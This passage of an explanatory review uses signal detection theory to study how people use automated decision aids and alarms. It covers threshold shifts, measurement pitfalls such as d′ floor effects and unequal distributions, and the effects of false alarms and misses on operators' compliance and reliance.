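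| Aid's accuracy | Operator's d′ | Correct without aid | Best shift | Correct with best shift | Correct with a shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 84.1% | 0.42 | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| 70% | 1 | 69.1% | 0.85 | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| 93% | 2 | 84.1% | 1.29 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 93% | 1 | 69.1% | 2.59 | 93.0% | 83.6% |

The fixed habit lowers performance by less than half a percentage point with the poor aid, but by more than nine points with the good aid and the hard task. Real people's habits may not be quite this rigid, but Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues similarly conclude that people fail to depend more on an aid when it gets better or their own task gets harder.

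An operator can gain a lot from an aid and still miss much of its potential benefit. In the last row, the operator with the fixed habit improves by 14.5 points, more than in any other row, but also falls furthest short of the possible gain. The laboratory results are therefore compatible with those of Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), who found that airport screeners benefited greatly from a sensitive aid when their unaided performance was lower, and only slightly when it was high.

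### Why people shift too little

One possible explanation is conservatism, people's tendency to adjust too little even without an aid. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* measured how far observers moved their criterion when the base rate changed. Their criterion was further from the best position when the images were fainter, and the error was about the same size in both of the study's groups. The result for fainter images matches the finding about hard tasks in *Leaving money on the table*, so at least part of the problem is probably unrelated to how people feel about machines.

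Distrust of machines may still be one reason people underuse an aid's advice. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that people working with an aid whose d′ was 3 combined their judgements with the aid's much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. McCarley takes this as a sign that people strongly underuse automation. But two people are often closer in ability than a person and an aid that good, and advice from a partner of equal ability calls for only a moderate shift in threshold. Someone who made the same moderate shift for every partner would look efficient with a human and inefficient with the aid. A cleaner test would give people identical advice and tell half of them that it came from a person.

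People may also underrate the aid or overrate themselves. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for both. In one experiment it describes, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told three groups that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent reliable, when it was 75 per cent reliable for all of them. The groups told 60 and 75 per cent underestimated its reliability even after using it. One proposed reason is that people expect a machine to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. The review also cites De Vries and colleagues, who found that the gap between people's trust in a system and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted whether they handed over control.

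The formula for the best shift gives a rough check on whether distrust of the aid or overconfidence explains the small shifts among people judging dots. Their thresholds would have been correct for an aid that was right about 78 per cent of the time. People who read "93 per cent" and then watched the aid make mistakes could quite believably have treated it as somewhat worse than that. Overconfidence would have had to be much more extreme to justify such small shifts with a 93 per cent aid. Participants would have had to think that they were right on about 99 per cent of images by themselves, although the feedback showed them that they were wrong on about one in six. Overconfidence may have contributed, but it can hardly be the main cause in this case.

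Experience with an aid does not always correct such beliefs. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes with aids that were right 82 or 50 per cent of the time, each represented by its own cartoon figure. The students worked with one aid per session. When aids of different reliability were mixed at random in a second experiment, reliability had less effect on performance. People may need consecutive trials with one aid to learn how reliable it is.

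### Shifting or deferring

All these explanations assume that people weigh the advice against their own evidence but give it too little weight. People might instead adopt the aid's verdict in a random share of disagreements, without weighing it. As with Dunn's coin toss, this would also make their measured criterion follow the advice. The difference matters in practice because a person who defers at random is as likely to overrule the aid on a hunch as on strong evidence.

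Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts to their data and found practically no difference. On a measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity, where lower scores are better, the threshold account scored 2375 and the deference account 2374. They leaned towards the threshold account because the deference account fitted best only if people's rates of deference were spread evenly from never to always, and they thought it unlikely that people would have no common tendency.

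*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants judged from uncertain numerical readings whether there was a signal. The readings varied more for some groups than for others, which made their task harder. The paper compares the threshold account, the deference account, and a mixture in which a person randomly uses one strategy or the other on each trial. The mixture fitted best, which suggests that people give the advice too little weight on some trials and simply follow it on others.

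People may also differ more than Bartlett and McCarley supposed. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while looking for people in photographs from a simulated drone. The students could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from the joystick. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time when it raised an alarm and 84 per cent of the time when it stayed silent, but the students had to find this out for themselves. Schuler and Yang counted how often the students followed the aid without looking at the photographs.

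Over 100 trials, the average share of alarms that students followed unchecked rose from 29 to 54 per cent, and the share of silences from 44 to 65 per cent. Few students were slowly matching their behaviour to the aid's accuracy, although the averages made it look that way. By the last quarter, about 15 of the 41 followed almost every alarm unchecked, and about as many almost never did. Students in the second group were not necessarily ignoring the aid, since they may have checked the photographs after every alarm. The students' scores for finding people stayed about the same throughout while their joystick scores improved, so no longer checking mainly saved them time.

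Bartlett and McCarley's participants may not have divided in this way, because they had one task, had no reason to save time, and knew the aid's accuracy from the start. But wide variation in individual habits now seems less far-fetched than it did in 2017, which weakens the argument against random deference.

### When recommendations make people more liberal

The findings so far suggest that people use good advice too little. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, worry instead that AI recommendations lower the amount of evidence people demand without making them better at the task.

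Benk and Miller's 290 participants, British adults working online, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present in each. Some words seemed to fit a theme but did not. The AI's advice came from GPT-4, a large language model, and the researchers prepared it so that it was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants did ten trials with feedback and then ten without. A control group had no help, and the other groups each had one of four kinds. The table shows how far each group's criterion lay below that of the control group.

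| Kind of help | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The kind of help had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. People who got only a recommendation averaged 29 seconds per decision, and those who explored the evidence themselves averaged 49. Benk and Miller call the change in criterion a "hidden bias" because anyone who measured only accuracy would have missed it.

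It is doubtful that this bias was a mistake. The baseline criterion was 1.16, which is very conservative. If half the puzzles contained the theme and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best criterion is zero. The recommendations moved people towards that. A conservative threshold makes sense for the forensic analyst Benk and Miller have in mind, who might accuse an innocent person, but a false alarm in a word puzzle harms nobody.

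The result for d′ is also only weak evidence that the AI did not help, because each phase had just ten trials. If five of them contained the theme, one extra hit would raise a participant's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Individual estimates of d′ are therefore very rough, and averaging over a group only partly makes up for that. The data also do not show a clear difference between the evidence tool and a plain recommendation. The two estimates, −0.09 and −0.19, differ by 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06.

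### How both findings can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the quality of the advice. An AI system that is right 70 per cent of the time, with its errors evenly balanced between misses and false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.05. With such an aid, a person with a d′ of 1 could reach at most roughly the 1.3 that Meyer and Kuchar calculated, and less if they used it imperfectly. A gain that small is easy to overlook in ten trials. The people judging dots had an aid that was clearly better than they were, and could have gained four times as much.

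Shared errors may have reduced the gain further. The aid in the dots task made its mistakes at random, but GPT-4 was given the same misleading text as the participants and may well have made the same mistakes.

The two studies also measured different things. Bartlett and McCarley calculated the criterion separately for each verdict of the aid, while Benk and Miller calculated one criterion over all trials. A drop in the overall criterion does not show that people demanded less evidence, because it can also occur when they sometimes adopt the AI's verdict. Suppose a person with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 adopts the verdict of a balanced AI that is right 70 per cent of the time on one puzzle in five, and judges the other four as before. Their overall criterion drops by 0.31, close to the largest change that Benk and Miller found, and their d′ falls from 1 to 0.89, which would be hard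 to detect in ten trials. The criterion drops because the AI is less cautious than the person, whose own threshold has not changed.

That would also explain why the overall criterion did not change in the dots experiments. The participants and the aid were both already close to neutral, so agreeing with the aid more often could not make participants more liberal or more conservative overall. The example does not prove that Benk and Miller's participants deferred in this way. They may really have accepted weaker evidence for a theme once the AI had suggested it. Calculating the criterion separately for "theme" and "no theme" recommendations would help to show whether it changed only after "theme" recommendations.

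The experiments also differed in feedback. The people judging dots learned after every answer whether they were right. In the word puzzles, feedback stopped after the first ten trials, and the two groups given a plain or an explained recommendation were significantly more liberal in the second ten. Benk and Miller suggest that recommendations act as a "moving anchor" that gradually shifts people's strategy. The control group showed no such drift, so neither practice nor the end of feedback can explain it alone. But continued feedback might have limited the drift.

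Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the effect as novices. By expertise they mean knowledge of the task among lay people who were not chosen for any professional skill. Participants with more knowledge had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Unlike people who only know a lot about word puzzles, radiologists and baggage screeners also have training in when to raise an alarm and years of experience with the consequences.

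## How can a change of threshold be mistaken for a change in sensitivity?

Researchers have to infer sensitivity and criterion from hits and false alarms, and the inference can go wrong even when every count is correct.

### Scoring cases together or by the aid's verdict

Dunn again has a d′ of 1.5 and the aid a d′ of 2, and half the night's marks are aircraft. Dunn could judge every mark, lowering c to −0.75 after an alarm and raising it to 0.75 after silence, or could keep c at zero and toss a coin whenever the aid disagrees.

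| How Dunn uses the aid | c after alarm | c after silence | d′ within each verdict | Team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the threshold | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.74 |

If Dunn moves the threshold, a researcher who pools all the marks finds that d′ has risen from 1.5 to 2.20, and may conclude that Dunn now sees better. A researcher who scores flagged and unflagged marks separately finds a d′ of 1.5 in both groups, and may conclude that the aid did nothing, even though errors have fallen from 23 to 14 in every 100 marks. If Dunn instead tosses a coin in disagreements, separate scoring makes it look as if the aid has worsened Dunn's eyesight, because half of those decisions now have nothing to do with the mark.

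The criteria cannot show which method Dunn used, and the d′ within each verdict is not reliable evidence either. If Dunn's errors and the aid's have a correlation of 0.5, the distance between Dunn's two humps among flagged marks shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.9, even if Dunn never flips a coin.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that a better test would be to vary the strength of the signal and see whether people overrule the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong. Their data on dots cannot show whether the aid improved participants' perception, because all the models they fitted assumed that participants saw equally well with and without it.

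### When false alarms almost vanish

The function *z* is very steep when the false-alarm rate is near zero. Suppose an operator judges 100 noise cases and the researcher adds the usual half a case to each count. Going from no false alarms to one then lowers d′ by 0.40, while going from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 0.03. When false alarms are this rare, one accidental response can change d′ by more than an aid does.

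There is also a systematic error. For example, an operator might have a d′ of 3 throughout a watch but become more cautious halfway through. Each half contains 20 signals and 100 noise cases. The expected number of false alarms is 0.6 in the first half and 0.02 in the second, so the most likely count is zero in both.

| Half of the watch | True d′ | True c | Hits | False alarms | Measured d′ | Measured c |
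|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 3.08 | 1.04 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2.08 | 1.54 |

False alarms should have fallen along with hits, but there were already none. The formulas therefore turn a pure change of threshold into a large apparent loss of sensitivity and a smaller change of threshold. Conversely, an aid that only made this operator more liberal, moving c from 2 to 1, would seem to raise d′ by 1.

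Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that this floor effect could explain why people seem to lose sensitivity during long watches. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 experiment and dispute its conclusion in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. For 12 minutes, participants saw words one at a time and responded to the names of four-legged animals. Thomson and his coauthors included the names of 50 other animals as lures to provoke false alarms. When they counted false alarms to all non-target words, sensitivity fell and the criterion became more conservative, as usual. When they counted only false alarms to lures, the criterion still became more conservative but sensitivity did not fall.

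Fraulini and colleagues object that the lures created three kinds of item: signals, lures and ordinary words. The task therefore has three distances between distributions and two possible thresholds, so analysing only signals and lures leaves out part of it. They add that having no false alarms distorts the measured criterion as well as d′, so it gives no reason to attribute the result to a change in criterion. They also cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a consistent loss of sensitivity. Thomson's participants did the task online and could choose where they did it and who was with them.

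The last objection is now weaker, because *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Hancock and Szalma, 2019) partially replicated the results with 130 people in a laboratory. Two people who had signed the reply co-wrote that paper. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging studies does not remove an error they share. The point about the criterion is correct, as the measured c of 1.54 in the example shows, but it makes both figures doubtful and does not make d′ reliable. Fraulini and colleagues accept that thresholds shift during a watch but deny that this explains the whole decline.

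A better experiment would start with enough false alarms for a decline to be measurable. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8. Detection declines within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat the test many times in one session. False alarms have been rare in this task too, but researchers could use instructions, rewards or more frequent signals to make people more willing to respond at the start.

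### Humps of unequal width

The assumption that the two humps are equally wide probably fails for luggage, because some prohibited items are obvious and others are hard to recognise, which widens the signal hump.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested what this does to the usual measures. Airport screeners judged 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item such as a gun, a knife or a bomb. In two blocks they worked as they would at a checkpoint. In the other two they were to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten of the 31 screeners did not become more liberal, and the analysis left them out. The averages for the rest were:

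| Prohibited items | Instruction | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | A′ | dₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known from training | Normal | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.25 | 0.916 | 2.03 |
| Known from training | Liberal | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 0.899 | 2.08 |
| New | Normal | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.63 | 0.851 | 1.28 |
| New | Liberal | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.817 | 1.19 |

According to d′, the screeners became worse at detection when they checked every object, although they also took longer. An eye tracker showed that they looked at the prohibited items about as often under both instructions, so the change was probably in their decisions and not in their search. The measure dₐ, which allows for humps of different widths, showed no significant change:

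dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The parameter s is the width of the noise hump divided by the width of the signal hump. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Sterchi and colleagues took a value of 0.6 for s from earlier studies, then checked it in a second experiment, which traced the ROC curve from 124 screeners' confidence ratings. When both rates are converted with *z*, the points on the curve should lie roughly on a straight line with slope s. The points did lie roughly on a straight line, with an average slope of 0.54.

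That value will not suit every task. For a poor detector, a slope of 0.5 would implausibly imply performance worse than guessing at some thresholds. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating the result with slopes of both 0.5 and 1. If the two results agree, the conclusion does not depend on the exact widths. They also recommend checking the raw rates first, because the choice of measure matters mainly when hits and false alarms move in the same direction. In the dots experiments they moved in opposite directions, so the gain found there is unlikely to depend on the measure.

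An aid that makes operators more willing to raise an alarm can therefore seem to lower sensitivity if the signal distribution is wider than the noise distribution, or to raise it if the false-alarm rate is near zero. No standard correction can handle both cases, and collecting more data does not help. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein simulated memory experiments that compared two conditions with the same sensitivity but different criteria. A valid measure should show a significant difference in sensitivity about 5 per cent of the time, by chance. For common measures, including d′ and A′, the rate rose to 100 per cent as the numbers of participants and trials grew. With few exceptions, dₐ was unaffected.

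### Why A′ and B″ do not help

Researchers often choose A′ and B″ because they have a reputation for needing no assumptions about the humps. A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point, and B″ measures the criterion. When the hit rate exceeds the false alarm rate, the formulas are

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B″ = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

Many different ROC curves pass through any one point, so calculating A′ requires assuming a shape. The assumed curve is symmetrical, like the one used for d′, which is why A′ also fell when the screeners became more liberal.

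A′ and B″ also fail to separate sensitivity from threshold when there are no false alarms. The operator whose hits fell from 14 to 6, with no false alarms in either half, would have an A′ of 0.925 in the first half and 0.825 in the second. B″ would be 1 in both halves, because its numerator and denominator are equal when F is zero. If the operator had changed only the threshold, these results would wrongly suggest that only sensitivity had changed.

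### Lapses of attention

People sometimes stop paying attention and answer without regard to the evidence. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold daydreams through one case in ten and raises no alarm on those cases. The hit rate drops from 93 to 84 per cent and the false alarm rate from 6.7 to 6.0 per cent. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.55 and a c of 0.28, although neither has changed on the cases the operator looks at.

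Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2024), in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain why a better formula cannot separate a change of threshold from a change in sensitivity. Performance depends on four unknowns: sensitivity, threshold, how often attention lapses, and how often the person guesses "signal" during a lapse. A hit rate and a false alarm rate provide only two values, which are not enough to determine all four.

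Researchers can get more information by presenting signals of many strengths and plotting how often people report a signal at each strength. The resulting *psychometric curve* is usually S-shaped. A change of criterion shifts the curve sideways, while a change of sensitivity makes it steeper or flatter. Lapses and guesses change the heights at which the curve levels off, since an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals.

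Gyles and colleagues used a model based on the same idea. Participants read columns of three-digit readings and judged whether there was a signal. Between the first four minutes and the last four, lapses became more frequent and people guessed "signal" less often, but they estimated the average reading more precisely when attentive. These changes partly cancelled out, and the hit and false alarm rates changed little.

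Psychometric curves can still mislead if the model fitted to them is wrong. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on 356 people who judged the distance between two small marks, found more lapses and a more conservative criterion over time, but strong evidence against a loss of sensitivity. It also reanalysed an earlier study and traced the apparent loss of sensitivity there to a badly specified model.

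The method would suit research on aids. A person who sometimes copies the aid without looking resembles someone whose attention lapses, except that the aid supplies the guess. Separate curves for flagged and unflagged cases could distinguish copying from a moved threshold. Copying would raise the bottom of the curve when the aid gives an alarm and lower the top when it doesn't, while a moved threshold would shift the whole curve sideways.

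### Rare signals and unknown misses

Half the images in Sterchi and colleagues' tests contained a prohibited item, but very few bags at a real checkpoint do. Telling screeners to work as usual cannot recreate that rarity. Sterchi and colleagues cite several experiments in which rarer targets led to fewer hits and fewer false alarms. A screener with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold in the test would find 84 per cent of the threats. With the same d′ but a stricter threshold at the checkpoint, a c of 1.5, the screener would find 31 per cent.

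An alarm from the aid is also less likely to be correct when signals are rare. In Dunn's task, 84 per cent of the aid's alarms are correct when half the marks are aircraft, but only about one in 190 is correct when one mark in a thousand is an aircraft. The ideal distance between Dunn's two thresholds stays the same, but both should be far more conservative when aircraft are rare. A test with many signals may therefore show how far apart people set their thresholds, but not where they will set them at work.

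Data from real work have the right base rate but usually don't include misses, because nobody opens the bags that screeners clear. For example, an airport might check 100,000 bags in the year before it installs an aid and 100,000 in the year after. In the first year, screeners stop 1,000 bags and find 10 threats. In the second, they stop 2,000 and find 14. The airport can't tell whether detection improved, because it doesn't know how many threats screeners missed each year.

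| Threats present each year | Hit rate before | Hit rate after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | 93% | 2.76 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The same records are consistent with either a large gain in sensitivity or a slight loss. Searching 1,000 of the cleared bags by hand would do little to show which occurred, because even with 100 threats a year the search would find fewer than one on average. The airport could instead insert a known number of artificial threats, but the result would depend on how closely they resembled real ones. In medical screening, some missed cancers are discovered later, which partly solves this problem.

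### What a study has to report

To show whether an aid improved detection or moved the threshold, a study needs to report at least:

- The number of cases for every combination of truth, aid's verdict and operator's decision, along with hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for comparable operators without the aid. From these counts a reader can calculate team sensitivity, the advice-dependent criterion and the aid's performance alone.
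- The base rate in the study and in the real job, and what operators knew about the base rate, the aid's accuracy and the cost of each error.
- Confidence ratings or results at several signal strengths, unless hits rose and false alarms fell.
- How the researchers treated counts of zero, and how they established the truth about cases that neither the operator nor the aid reported.

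## What do false alarms and misses do to operators in process control?

In a chemical plant or a power station, an alarm usually goes off when a measurement such as temperature or pressure crosses a limit. Designers tend to set the limit so that even a slight deviation triggers the alarm, because a missed fault can cause an explosion, while a false alarm mostly wastes an operator's time. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. In signal detection terms, the alarm has a very liberal criterion, which produces false alarms that operators have to work with.

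### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector checks a pump a million times, and the pump is faulty on 100 of those checks. The detector flags 99 per cent of faults and only 1 per cent of normal states, which gives it a d′ of 4.65, far above that of any operator or aid discussed so far. It will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. About one alarm in a hundred is true, because the pump is normal on almost every check.

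The designers could raise the detector's threshold until it flags only one normal state in 10,000. That would cut the false alarms to 100, but the detector would find only 82 of the faults, and more than half of its alarms would still be false. The liberal setting finds about 17 more faults, with roughly 600 extra false alarms for each one. That may be justified where a missed fault could kill people.

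A lower alarm threshold helps only if operators keep acting on alarms. If the false alarms led them to ignore one true alarm in five, they would deal with 79 faults, fewer than the 82 that the conservative setting finds. Psychologists use the term *cry wolf effect* for people's tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or not at all, after many false ones.

Operators rarely know a detector's hit rate or false alarm rate. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), they learn from experience how often an alarm is true and how often silence means nothing is wrong. Both depend on the base rate as well as on the detector, so the same alarm can seem trustworthy in one plant and useless in another.

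### Compliance and reliance as shifts of threshold

Joachim Meyer argued in the early 2000s that people respond to alarms and to silence in two largely separate ways. False alarms should mainly lower compliance, so that people hesitate when the alarm goes off. Misses should mainly lower reliance, so that people keep watching when it is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both as shifts from the criterion a person uses without the alarm:

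compliance = c alone − c after an alarm

reliance = c after silence − c alone

The earlier formulas for the best thresholds also give the best size of each shift:

best compliance = ln[H(aid) / F(aid)] / d′operator

best reliance = ln{[1 − F(aid)] / [1 − H(aid)]} / d′operator

The table shows what this means for an operator with a d′ of 1.5.

| Alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Best compliance | Best reliance |
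|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Same hit rate, more false alarms | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| Same false alarm rate, more misses | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Balanced alarm with a lower threshold | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 2.27 |

Meyer's claim approximately describes how an ideal operator would behave. Extra false alarms should reduce compliance a lot and reliance a little, and extra misses should do the reverse. A fail-safe setting, as in the last row, should make the operator less ready to believe an alarm but much readier to trust silence. The second effect benefits the plant because the operator can do other work while the alarm is silent.

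Neither formula includes the base rate, so an operator who ignores most alarms because faults are rare may still be complying with them by the right amount. If faults occur in 1 per cent of cases and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the operator's best c with the fail-safe alarm in the table is 2.23 after an alarm, compared with 3.06 when working alone. The operator would therefore act on only 7 per cent of true alarms. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the best c after an alarm falls to about −0.84, and the operator should act on 94 per cent of true alarms.

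### Do false alarms lower reliance too?

If an alarm never misses a fault, operators can safely trust its silence, however many false alarms it raises. False alarms should therefore not affect their reliance on it. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick and report when a gauge left its safe range. The range changed every 30 seconds, so monitoring the gauge took some mental arithmetic. A failure occurred on half of the 80 test trials.

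One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm caught only 8 of the 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The students in the last two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

| Group | d′ for failures | Seconds to respond when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
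| No alarm | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, without the alarm) |
| Perfect alarm | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures still acted on nearly all of its true alarms, and they responded about as fast as students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Compared with students who had no alarm, those who got many false alarms took longer to respond when an alarm was true, and their d′ was significantly lower. They also controlled the joystick worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even on normal trials when their alarm stayed silent. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students kept looking at the gauge unnecessarily, which means that false alarms had lowered their reliance as well as their compliance.

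One possible reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. The sound of the alarm may also disrupt the other task. Or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, which would be preparation rather than distrust. Dixon and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because these students were slower to decide once the alarm sounded.

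The criterion and the response times give different pictures of compliance. The students with many false alarms acted on 93 per cent of true alarms and 35 per cent of false ones. These averages give a criterion of about −0.55 after an alarm. If both errors are equally bad, the best value was about −0.12, because slightly more than half of their alarms were true. So they were somewhat too ready to report a failure after an alarm, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Their distrust showed in the extra time they took to respond. The students with many misses had a criterion of about −0.36 after silence, against a best value of 0.09. They reported 95 per cent of the failures that their alarm missed, but they also reported a failure on 18 per cent of normal trials.

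Other studies differ on how strongly false alarms affect compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested sound cues for road hazards and found that when the errors included false alarms, participants ignored the cues whether reliability was high or low. It also cites driving simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the false alarm rate.

### What people watch while the alarm is silent

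An eye tracker can measure reliance more directly than a joystick. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, recorded where 65 students looked during a simulated flight. The students steered, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. There were 16 engine failures in each of three ten-minute blocks. Four groups had an alarm that never went off falsely but missed some failures. A fifth group had no alarm.

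| Failures flagged by the alarm | Failures detected by alarm and student together | Share of the alarm's misses that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | – |
| 68.75% | 91% | 70% |
| 75% | 92% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 96% | 33% |

The last column follows from the other two if every failure the alarm flagged counts as detected. Students with the two poorer alarms caught the failures their alarm missed almost as often as people with no alarm caught failures overall. Students with the best alarm caught only a third of the failures it missed. That figure is rough, because the best alarm missed only one failure in each block, but it fits the eye-tracking data. Students with the two better alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, while those with the poorest alarm looked at them more and more over the three blocks, as did people without an alarm.

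The increase in looking occurred only while the alarm was silent, as one would expect if misses affect reliance but not compliance. The extra watching also harmed steering. Students with the poorest alarm began with the smallest steering errors, but their steering got worse while the other groups' improved, and by the last block all groups were about equal.

The students with the best alarm had two other tasks and an alarm that rarely missed anything, so they had good reason to watch the gauges less. They and their alarm together missed 4 per cent of failures, and it would be unfair to call them complacent on this evidence. Onnasch and colleagues report how many failures were detected but not how often students reported failures that had not happened, so it is unknown whether the students' thresholds changed.

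### Ignoring an alarm

People can respond to an alarm they distrust by ignoring it or by checking it, and Manzey and colleagues designed four experiments to distinguish the two responses. The 256 participants, all students, ran a simulated chemical plant. Containers of product arrived about every ten seconds, and a detector marked each one as bad with a red light or good with a green light. The students could send each container back for reworking or let it pass, and they also had to calculate and order supplies of chemicals. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5.

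The detector always had a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.4, which gives a d′ of 1.09. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between groups.

| Bad containers | Red lights that were true | Green lights that were true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% |
| 18% | 30% | 93% |
| 33% | 50% | 86% |
| 54% | 70% | 72% |
| 81% | 90% | 41% |

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the detector, so their own d′ was zero. The formula for the best criterion, ln(β)/d′, therefore has no finite answer unless β is exactly 1. A student should obey every red light if more than half are true, and ignore every one if fewer than half are.

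Most students whose alarms were true 70 or 90 per cent of the time obeyed nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true 50 per cent of the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed nearly all. Obeying some alarms at random loses points, though it feels like a sensible compromise. If 30 per cent of alarms are true, a student who ignores them all is right 70 per cent of the time, while one who obeys a random 30 per cent of them is right only 58 per cent of the time.

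Ignoring alarms was therefore the best policy for these payoffs, and it also left more time for ordering chemicals. In a real plant it could be disastrous. If 10 per cent of alarms are true, an operator should obey every alarm when a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that where operators cannot check alarms and misses are much worse than false alarms, managers should order them to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with collision warnings in the cockpit. Where most alarms are true and no check is possible, they see little reason to involve a person.

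### Checking it first

The second experiment gave 80 other students a button that revealed the true state of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order chemicals. The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. No student ignored more than nine alarms in ten, and the students checked most alarms even when 90 per cent were false.

Students with the least reliable alarms made the best decisions about them, because they checked nearly every one. Students decided correctly on 98 per cent of alarms when only 10 per cent were true, but on 87 per cent when 90 per cent were true. Many in the latter group obeyed alarms without checking and accepted some mistakes.

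The students seemed more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss, although they lost two points for either. Obeying an alarm that is 90 per cent likely to be true carries the same risk of error as ignoring one that is 90 per cent likely to be false, but the students did the first far more often. Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of doubtful alarms "over-checking", but it was not very wasteful under the experiment's scoring. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, a student who ignored them all would have missed four bad containers in every hundred and lost 16 points. In the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms, students who could check sent on average 14 fewer orders per hundred containers than students in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. So checking lost students only a little in the worst case, and it gained them many points when half the alarms were true.

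Unlike a change of threshold, a check gives the operator new evidence. In this experiment the evidence was perfect, so every checked decision was right and the operator's sensitivity on those cases was as high as possible. After an alarm, the operator has two thresholds, one for deciding to check and one for deciding to act. A slow response may mean that the operator distrusts the alarm but is handling it well.

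In the third experiment (60 students), lengthening the check from eight seconds to about 14 reduced checking only slightly. In the fourth, another 60 students had the shorter check but also had to exchange coolant in the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The cry wolf effect returned with this third task. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than nine in ten. When 70 per cent were true, students now obeyed most alarms without checking them. At 30 per cent, checking was still the most common response.

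Extra work also made students rely more on green lights. In the second experiment, when 93 per cent of green lights were correct, students checked about 40 per cent of them without the coolant task but only about 9 per cent with it. When 98 per cent were correct, students without the coolant task checked almost none.

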